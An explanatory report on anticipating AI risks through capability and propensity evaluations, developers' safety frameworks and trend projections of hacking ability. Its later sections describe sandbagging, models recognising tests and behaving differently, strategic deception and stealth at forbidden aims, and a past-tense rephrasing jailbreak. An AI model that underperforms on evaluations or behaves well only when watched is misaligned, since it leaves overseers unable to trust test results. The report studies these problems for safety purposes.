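# Using Evaluation Evidence and Stakeholder Input to Anticipate AI Risks

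## What it means to anticipate an AI risk

Anticipating an AI risk means judging how an AI system might cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, before anyone has been harmed and while there is still time to prevent it. The evidence comes from AI companies and government institutes that test what new models can do, forecasters who extend the trends, researchers who run trials with human volunteers, and people who know a particular workplace or service and can describe what could go wrong there.

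### Ability, hazard, risk and harm

When a model could help a criminal break into a company's computer network, people use the word "risk" for several different facts about that model, and it helps to separate them.

The model's ability is what it can do, such as finding a flaw in the software the company runs and writing code that exploits it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. The model would have this ability even if the developer kept it on a disconnected machine.

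A hazard also depends on the surroundings. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead" to harm. These harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. They locate hazards in a system's design, training and operating context, not simply in the model. In the example, the hazard appears when the developer sells access to anyone with a credit card and companies leave old software running.

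Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* illustrates this with a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm faces a 2% chance each year of a break-in costing £5 million. Its expected loss is £100,000 a year. Installing software updates promptly might halve the probability, and good backups might halve the cost, without changing the model's ability.

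Once the criminal gets in, locks the firm's files and stops its work for a week, harm has occurred and the event is an incident. If an administrator notices the intruder and disconnects the server in time, the event is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda count as a hazard.

### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when the testers push it to do its best. They might build a practice network with known flaws, give the model hacking tools and plenty of computing time, and record how far it gets into the network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Success is therefore good evidence of ability, but failure is ambiguous because the testers may have supplied poor tools or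 a clumsy prompt. Elicitation means the tools, prompts, training and computing time that testers use to bring out a system's full ability.

A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Testers could pose as someone with no authority over a network, ask the system for help getting into it, and count how often it refuses. Or they could give the system an ordinary maintenance job and check whether it breaks into a machine nobody asked it to touch.

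A system's tendencies have to be modelled differently from its abilities. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability that a system completes a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how steeply the probability changes with the gap between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and more ability always raises the probability of success. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too cautious or too risk-seeking chooses badly. The researchers therefore multiply a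 rising S-curve by a falling one, which makes the probability of success highest in a middle range of the tendency. In their experiments on six families of language models, ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Measuring AI tendencies is still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides scoring guides for 28 tendencies, along with questions that a language model wrote, each to detect a particular range of a tendency. A second model then rated the questions without seeing the intended ranges. Of 8,374 questions, it matched both ends of the range exactly on 30.5% and came within one step of both ends, on a seven-step scale, on 83.2%. This level of agreement would support a rough comparison of systems better than a precise cut-off.

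Both sorts of test are relevant to the break-in. A highly skilled model that refuses every criminal's request is less dangerous than its skill suggests, as long as it keeps refusing. But people can modify a model they have downloaded or find wordings that get past its refusals, so a cautious tester wants to know what the model could do if it stopped refusing.

Either result can serve as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the harm it signals. If each new model gets further into the practice network than the last, testers can see the trend before any criminal has a model that can complete the attack. Lead time is the time between the warning and when the harm becomes possible. If testers raise the alarm in March and a model that can complete the attack goes on sale in September, the lead time is six months, and a safeguard that takes nine months to build arrives three months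 late. Some developers therefore set an alert threshold below the level that worries them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose alert is triggered when that level "may be reached before the evaluations are run again".

Good indicators are scarce. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* listed the lack of real-time early warning of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field. It suggested tracking, among other things, the share of a company's code that AI writes and the number and length of the experiments that AI agents run. The companies are in the best position to collect these figures, so outsiders depend on them to share the results.

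### From a test to a safeguard

A test result protects people only if someone infers from the score what the model would do in the world, someone with authority decides that the inference calls for action, and someone puts in place a safeguard that works. A warning fails if the test or any of these steps fails. If the test, the inference, the decision and the safeguard each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another, all four succeed only about two times in three.

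All four links have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe models that score too high on some benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, because they reach the right answers by shortcuts. They also describe experiments in which models performed below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Inflated scores can raise a false alarm, and sandbagging can leave a dangerous ability unnoticed.

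Inferring real-world risk from a test is harder still, because a practice network has no night-shift administrator and the criminal's patience and skill are unknown. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) addresses where to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a system needs stronger safeguards. It argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, calculated with an explicit model of the routes to harm and the conditions under which the developer releases the system. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks on this basis, but important numerical uncertainties remain. There is less data for biological weapons, and a key missing input is expert estimates of how much an AI system would help at each stage. Even so, writing out the calculation lets critics see which numbers are guesses and dispute them.

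Decisions stall for largely non-scientific reasons. Developers often keep much of what they learn from internal tests private, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A regulator may learn about a risk late or lack the legal power to act on it. Even after safeguards are in place, they can fail. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

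### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic statement of the timing problem. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that the effects will occur and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, other technologies and interests have developed around the technology, making change slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could have altered it easily, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but the car is very hard to change.

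Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless at the early stage. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires estimating how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have priced the monitoring of exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that most technologies lie between ignorance and hindsight, where people can predict to varying degrees. Capability tests are useful in that middle ground. A practice break-in shows whether one of the conditions necessary for robbery is in place, though not how many firms criminals will rob.

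*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with pollutants from a new industrial process. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of competent operators could build in layers of protection. They struggled with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define, and with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. General-purpose AI looks much more like the cases where regulators struggled. The break-in is a mixed case because security staff already know how intruders move through a network and what stops them, but not how many more people will attempt a break-in once a model can do the skilled part.

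The International AI Safety Reports, which governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was concerned with technologies becoming harder to change, but the evidence dilemma arises more because evidence gathers slowly while AI changes quickly. The best systems improve from month to month, major legislation typically takes years, and a careful study of one model may appear after its developer has replaced it. The reports have had the same difficulty. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing an early update because a yearly report could not keep up.

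### Earlier attempts to look ahead

Governments were trying to anticipate the effects of new technologies before AI became a concern. In 1969 a US House committee held hearings on Congressman Emilio Daddario's proposal for a board to give Congress "early warning" of what such technologies might do. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Its basic function, according to the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2001), was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Technology assessment of this kind was mainly done by experts for lawmakers, though later versions included ordinary citizens as assessors.

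Anticipatory governance grew out of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, finds hardly any use of the term before 2001, though he connects it with the "anticipatory democracy" the writer Alvin Toffler called for some thirty years earlier. A 2003 US law required regular public input into nanotechnology research, and Guston's centre at Arizona State University won federal funding to work out how to provide it. The aim was to manage a technology while that is still possible. Guston insists that anticipation differs from prediction. His centre had people deliberate over several plausible futures, brought the public into the discussion, and put social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers. One scenario workshop led a team developing an early-diagnosis device to change its research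 focus.

Critics replied that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern and that the public knew almost nothing about it. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) reviews these objections. The second has less force for AI, which at least 700 million people were using every week by early 2026. The OECD has since adapted the approach, and its *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* sets out five elements for AI, including stakeholder engagement and agile regulation (rules designed for quick and repeated revision).

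### Stakeholders and affected people

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a decision. If the decision concerns models that can break into networks, the stakeholders include the developer, firms that sell security software, insurers and the companies that criminals might attack. Affected people are the stakeholders who would bear the harm, such as the patients and staff of a hospital whose network is attacked. A consultation can include many stakeholders but hardly any affected people, because patients, unlike developers, usually can't pay someone to attend. Their absence matters all the more because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, third parties bear much of the harm from AI, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent it.

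People outside the developer can explain how harm would occur. The hospital's technicians may know that the pumps on one ward run on software nobody can update while the pumps are in use. A nurse may know that staff stopped using the backup paper records years ago. Both facts affect how much harm a break-in would do, and no capability test would reveal either. According to Bengio and colleagues, many specialists think risk analysis finds more when it includes the communities a system affects.

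Stakeholder input can also supply a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Testing and modelling might show that releasing a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that a hospital loses its records. Expertise in computer security does not settle whether better software justifies that added risk, because that is a question about values. Companies currently often answer it implicitly, through their own policies and practices. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

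Officials have to treat these two contributions differently. They can check a claim about the pumps by inspecting them, and drop the claim if it is wrong. But if a patient would rather forgo the better software than run the extra risk, inspection can't prove the patient wrong. Officials can only weigh that preference against those of other people, including the patients whom the software would help.

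## Capability tests as early warning

To use a practice break-in as a warning, a developer must decide beforehand which real attacks it represents and what score would be alarming. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" for this purpose and promised to run them often enough to be warned before a model became dangerously capable. The company has revised its rules three times since, most recently in April 2026 with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

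### Building the test

Capability testing starts with identifying who would attack whom, and by what steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company did this for cyberattacks. The company's researchers studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, including data thefts, state espionage and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to acting inside its network, and asked one or two specialists what each phase would have cost the attacker. They then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

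A test result can be linked to harm by estimating how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs £100,000, of which £40,000 pays a specialist to write the code that breaks into the system. A model that does half the specialist's work cuts the cost of the attack by a fifth, so some criminals who previously couldn't afford it now can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to describe the attacker, the flaws exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for the bottlenecks where help from AI would matter most.

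The next step is to design proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks because evaluators can't have a model attack a real hospital. Google DeepMind chose four skills that its sample of attacks required: finding information about a target, building hacking tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden. It wrote 50 challenges with an outside partner, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. Each challenge tests a single bottleneck, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The partners later built 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model must scout a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it, and break in again.

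The testers then try to get the model's best performance. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a program that prompted it to plan and revise its plans, and let it run commands, write scripts and search the web. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough to count the challenge as solved. The number of attempts strongly affects the result, because a model with probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of succeeding at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Allowing many attempts is appropriate for an early warning test when attackers can also retry easily, but it overstates the danger if the first failed attempt would alert the victim.

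Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 whole attacks. It solved two of the 11 challenges through shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Specialists read the records of those attempts, judged that the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and kept them in the count.

### The critical level and the alert below it

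Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level when it gives attackers enough uplift (help beyond what they would have without generative AI) to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition doesn't specify how many challenges a model must solve. Specialists review the results and decide whether the model has reached the level, so a score alone never determines the outcome.

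The alert threshold is lower than the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model stays below the alert, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. If C is the score that corresponds to the critical level and g is the most that models could gain between rounds, the alert A must satisfy A ≤ C − g. For example, if C is 80 points and g is 15, the alert can be no higher than 65. The company calls the gap between the alert and the critical level a "safety buffer", and its size depends on an estimate of how fast models improve.

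In February 2025 Google DeepMind based the alert on a specific threshold for a set of evaluations. Under version 3.1 the alert "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information". The looser wording lets the company respond to evidence its tests miss, but makes it harder for an outsider to work out when the alert should have gone off.

Under the Google DeepMind framework, an alert leads the company to assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, but it doesn't stop a release. Most plans involve protecting the model's weights (the numbers that define it) from theft and making the released version harder to misuse by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and fixing weaknesses. If the company considers the risk acceptable and the critical level distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.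 Once a model reaches the critical level, the company must support its risk assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the model goes to outside customers.

The alert for cyberattacks has been on since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the buffer no longer gives assurance there, and the company has to show directly that each new model is below the critical level. It used the 13 whole-attack challenges to show this for Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 it did extra testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had greater cyber ability than its predecessor, and again placed the model between the alert and critical thresholds.

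An alert can also go off and then stop because the measure has changed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computing time on each question, crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, though later analysis did. The company then revised its method to weigh expected real-world harm more directly. Under the new method, the later Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions. The revision may well be an improvement, since answering biology questions is very different from making a weapon, and the company kept its precautions in place. Still, weaker models were not the reason the alert stopped. In November 2025 Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 Pro's information in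 this field as accurate and "occasionally actionable". Three months later it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable", though still lacking the novelty and detail needed at critical stages. Both models were below the alert threshold, so their alert status alone didn't show this change.

Version 3.1 partly addresses this by adding tracked capability levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. One level concerns weapons. Another concerns a model that is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

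Google DeepMind runs the full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, and repeats it for later versions only if they are materially more capable. In August 2026, for instance, it concluded that three new translation and transcription models were unlikely to reach any critical level because they had no relevant new abilities compared with earlier models (Google DeepMind, 2026). Skipping the full assessment is reasonable for transcription software, but it would be riskier for a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities had grown faster than its scores on ordinary tests.

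Developers can also limit who can use a model. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Other developers' triggers

Companies began publishing policies of this kind in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, every one it studied used capability thresholds.

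Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to scenarios that could produce them, with separate scenarios for skilled and unskilled attackers. Its trigger is how substantially a model would contribute to carrying out one of those scenarios. Google DeepMind's misuse levels also depend on a model's contribution to harm, so for both companies the choice of scenario matters as much as the score. If one company worried about beginners and another about experts, a model that helps beginners a great deal and experts hardly at all could cross the first company's threshold but not the second's.

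Google DeepMind uses a different sort of trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the first level when the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The acceleration has already happened by then, so any early warning has to come from an alert threshold set below that level. The company uses RE-Bench for this alert, a set of research tasks that each take a person several hours. On a scale where 1 matches a human-written solution, the average score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind reported that this was still below the alert threshold but didn't say what the threshold was, so readers can't tell how close the score came to it.

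The fullest comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored all twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave their reasons and quoted the company's policy.

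Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard of comparison is aviation, which has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could do much better without developing new practices. Warning systems are harder to improve by copying. The combined best practices scored only 39% on risk analysis, which includes thresholds, compared with 75% on governance. The SaferAI researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that are still being developed.

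Their ideal pairs two thresholds. If a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and both levels follow from a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on stating such a limit. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which came after this assessment, still uses the terms "severe" harm and "acceptable" risk.

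Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors. Under version 3.1 of its safety framework, for example, Google DeepMind may count a release as adding little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because a criminal would use the other model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the safeguards on the least careful release become the standard for all of them.

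The SaferAI scores measure whether a company has made a written commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A developer may test more or less thoroughly than its written policy suggests. The scores also involve subjective judgement. They are better evidence of how far outsiders can hold a company to its commitments than of how safe its models are.

### The precursor assumption

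An early warning depends on an easier ability appearing before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call the easier one a precursor capability and list what must be true for testing it to give adequate warning. Evaluators must have identified the ways future models will be able to cause harm. They must choose proxy tasks that measure the precursor properly and draw out the model's full ability at those tasks. The dangerous ability must require the precursor, and the gap between the two must be wide enough for a test to happen before the dangerous ability appears. Finally, evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable, including better data, better algorithms and more computing power, and use it to make accurate forecasts.

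Some orderings of abilities are very plausible. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a backdoor. Google DeepMind's cyber results also fit the hoped-for pattern, because its models became good at single steps while still failing every complete attack. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one field and two generations of models, and it doesn't establish how long the gap will last or that other dangerous abilities will develop in the same order.

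Testing for a precursor ability gives early warning only if that ability appears long enough before the dangerous one. This assumption can fail in several ways. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor sooner than expected and arrive between two rounds of testing. Both abilities may arrive together because they share a cause. For example, a training method that made models better at long plans might improve their work on single steps and whole attacks at once. Or the model may not need the precursor at all. A model that persuades an employee to hand over a password can get into a network without being able to exploit any software flaw, so a test of exploit-writing would give no warning.

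How much a missed early warning matters depends on the risk. If the concern is criminals misusing a released model, thorough tests before release can still catch an ability that appeared without warning, provided nobody has already stolen the model. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes might cause harm during training or internal use, before any pre-release test. Google DeepMind's current framework partly addresses this problem by requiring assessments of high-risk internal uses once a model reaches certain capability levels.

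Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody can currently justify the precursor assumption rigorously. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review the defence, and halt development where it is inadequate. They would agree that imperfect tests are worth running, but they object to treating the absence of a warning as proof of safety. A test that catches most dangers can still give useful warnings, but a developer who gets no warning needs another reason to be confident that the system is safe.

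### Why success tells testers more than failure

A model may fail a test only because of poor elicitation, and testers can't try every prompt, tool, computing budget and round of extra training. A capability score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

A test score can fall far below a model's true ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common software flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The model first succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it succeeded in 71% of cases with a single attempt and in all cases with several. Treating the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a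 factor of twenty.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the 13 whole-attack challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a model able to solve one attack in five would still fail all 13 about one time in eighteen. That calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of challenges, not for what the model might do with better tools.

Success can also mislead, for example when a model takes a shortcut or has seen the answers during training, so specialists read the records of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts. They had specific successes to check, but after a failure testers have to imagine what someone more skilful might have tried.

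The best defence of these tests is that evaluators don't always need to find a model's absolute limit. To judge misuse, they need to get more out of the model than criminals could. It helps that they can use a version that hasn't had safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service. This argument is fairly convincing for amateurs but weaker for states, whose skills are secret, and it fails if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Google DeepMind concedes that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does.

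A developer can also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it records that uncertainty and adds safeguards accordingly. Testers therefore have to give a reason to believe the model is below that level. A weak test then leads to more caution, as long as the testers recognise that it is weak.

### Saturated tests and artificial settings

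A test stops being useful as a warning when models solve nearly all of it. With 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, even a far more capable model could solve only one more. Google DeepMind had already retired its other cyber tests because they added little information beyond the main set.

Developers can prepare for this, as Google DeepMind did by commissioning the 13 whole-attack challenges before models had exhausted the older ones. But a test that is too hard also hides progress. If testers count only complete attacks, a model that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last both score zero. Recording how far a model gets would show the progress before its first complete success, which an early warning needs to detect.

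Artificial test settings can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A practice network without defenders is easier to attack than a real one, but it may also rule out an unusual approach that would work in the real world. Google DeepMind treats the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions on weapons as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A high score can therefore exaggerate the danger, because an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill. A low score gives some reassurance if the testers have drawn out what the model knows, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it is not reassuring if the dangerous task can be done without the tested knowledge.

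Since no single test avoids these problems, it helps to use several that are unlikely to fail in the same way. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company added open-ended questions, attempts by specialists to extract more than they could find on the web, outside testing, and early results from a laboratory trial with human participants. The specialists and outside testers mostly found that the model saved time but gave too little new or detailed information to increase the danger much. Their agreement is more persuasive than another multiple-choice score would have been.

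When the real activity already takes place inside the company, testers can observe it directly. For AI research, Google DeepMind looks at its own rate of progress as well as RE-Bench. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although models were automating some parts of it. Direct observation avoids the artificiality of a test, but the company can detect an acceleration this way only after it has begun.

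### Routes to harm that nobody listed

Every step so far depends on someone having thought of the danger. The SaferAI assessment found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They tend to work from a fixed list, with biological weapons and cyberattacks near the top. Google DeepMind's list has four fields. The company continues to consider others, but it has no threshold for a danger outside the list. A sudden rise in a model's general scores may prompt more tests, but they cover the same fields.

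To test for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the attacks that malicious people could think of and carry out, and specialists who study criminals are well placed to list many of these. Evaluators can add to the list through open-ended testing, in which people look for harmful uses, and through reports of what happens after release. Barnett and Thiergart think this reasoning works less well for a model acting on its own. Such a model has learned from far more varied material than any person has read, and it might find a route to harm that no human specialist would consider.

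### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It would let a model sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in a capability evaluation. In a propensity evaluation, the model might behave well because the situation looks like a test, but differently in ordinary use. Adding more test questions of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem, because the model could recognise those too.

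Researchers sometimes test a model by giving it an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. If it takes the chance, they have important evidence that it can't be trusted, but Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that declines may be trustworthy or may have recognized the test. Tests of abilities have the same imbalance, but here there is the added difficulty that more capable models may be better at recognizing tests.

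Developers can measure the skills a model would need to deceive its testers. Google DeepMind's situational awareness challenges test whether a model can work out facts about its own set-up and use them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11. The company's stealth challenges test whether a model can pursue a forbidden aim without raising suspicion, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but the company judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the skill to deceive without being caught.

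That argument holds only while models lack the skills. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, though its results on others were uneven and it remained below the alert threshold. In October, the Gemini 4 Argon report included evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The developer had relied on its models being unable to fool a test, and it now has to check whether they are doing so.

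A more direct remedy is to train the model further on examples of the task done well, which makes it harder for the model to keep doing the task badly. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software flaws, where people can supply the examples. It can't work the same way for an ability that exceeds anything humans can demonstrate.

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, for signs that a model has recognised the test or is holding back. In a check of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of these reasoning records appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the answer that followed. The company warns that this legibility may be fragile, and that the safety benefit could disappear if models begin to reason in ways that are harder to read.

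## Projecting test results onto future models

An alert threshold has to be crossed before a later model reaches the dangerous level, so the people setting it need to estimate how fast models are improving. They usually do this by trend projection, which involves testing successive models on the same scale, fitting a curve to the scores and extending it beyond the newest model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, uses this method to project models' hacking ability.

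### The length of hacking tasks that models complete

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Each task asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, such as a website. The researchers timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

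Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling curve to the results and find the task length at which it crosses 80%. In a simple version, the probability of success on a task that takes an expert t hours is σ(a − b log₂ t), where σ is the S-shaped curve from educational testing. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, the 80% time horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b) hours. If a hypothetical model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks (a = 0) and b is 0.7, its 50% horizon is one hour but its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

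The institute stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This fixed cap makes models from different dates comparable. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

The researchers fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. The curve is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 they estimated d at 8 months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the next month, called this an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat its trends as a forecast.

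By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At that rate a horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold if it doubles every 8 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, so the faster rate wasn't limited to its own tests.

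Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends. In May the institute couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

Part of the difficulty was that the tests had become too easy. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. The institute had few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once the testers removed the token cap. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, researchers can't see where its success rate starts to fall, so they know only that its horizon is long.

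METR has the same problem with software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Lowering the recent points more than the earlier ones also reduces the estimated growth rate.

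Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress would seem to speed up as models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if their underlying ability were growing at a constant rate.

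### How the computing budget changes the trend

The 2.5-million-token cap turned out to matter more than any of these problems. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, repeated the tests with much larger budgets. For the best models, raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the suite in May, so the estimate probably depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

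The cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", one of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated company networks for a model to attack). No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

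Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. Until late 2025, many models got stuck early, and extra tokens mostly added cost. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Testing with a low token cap therefore underestimates new models more than old ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

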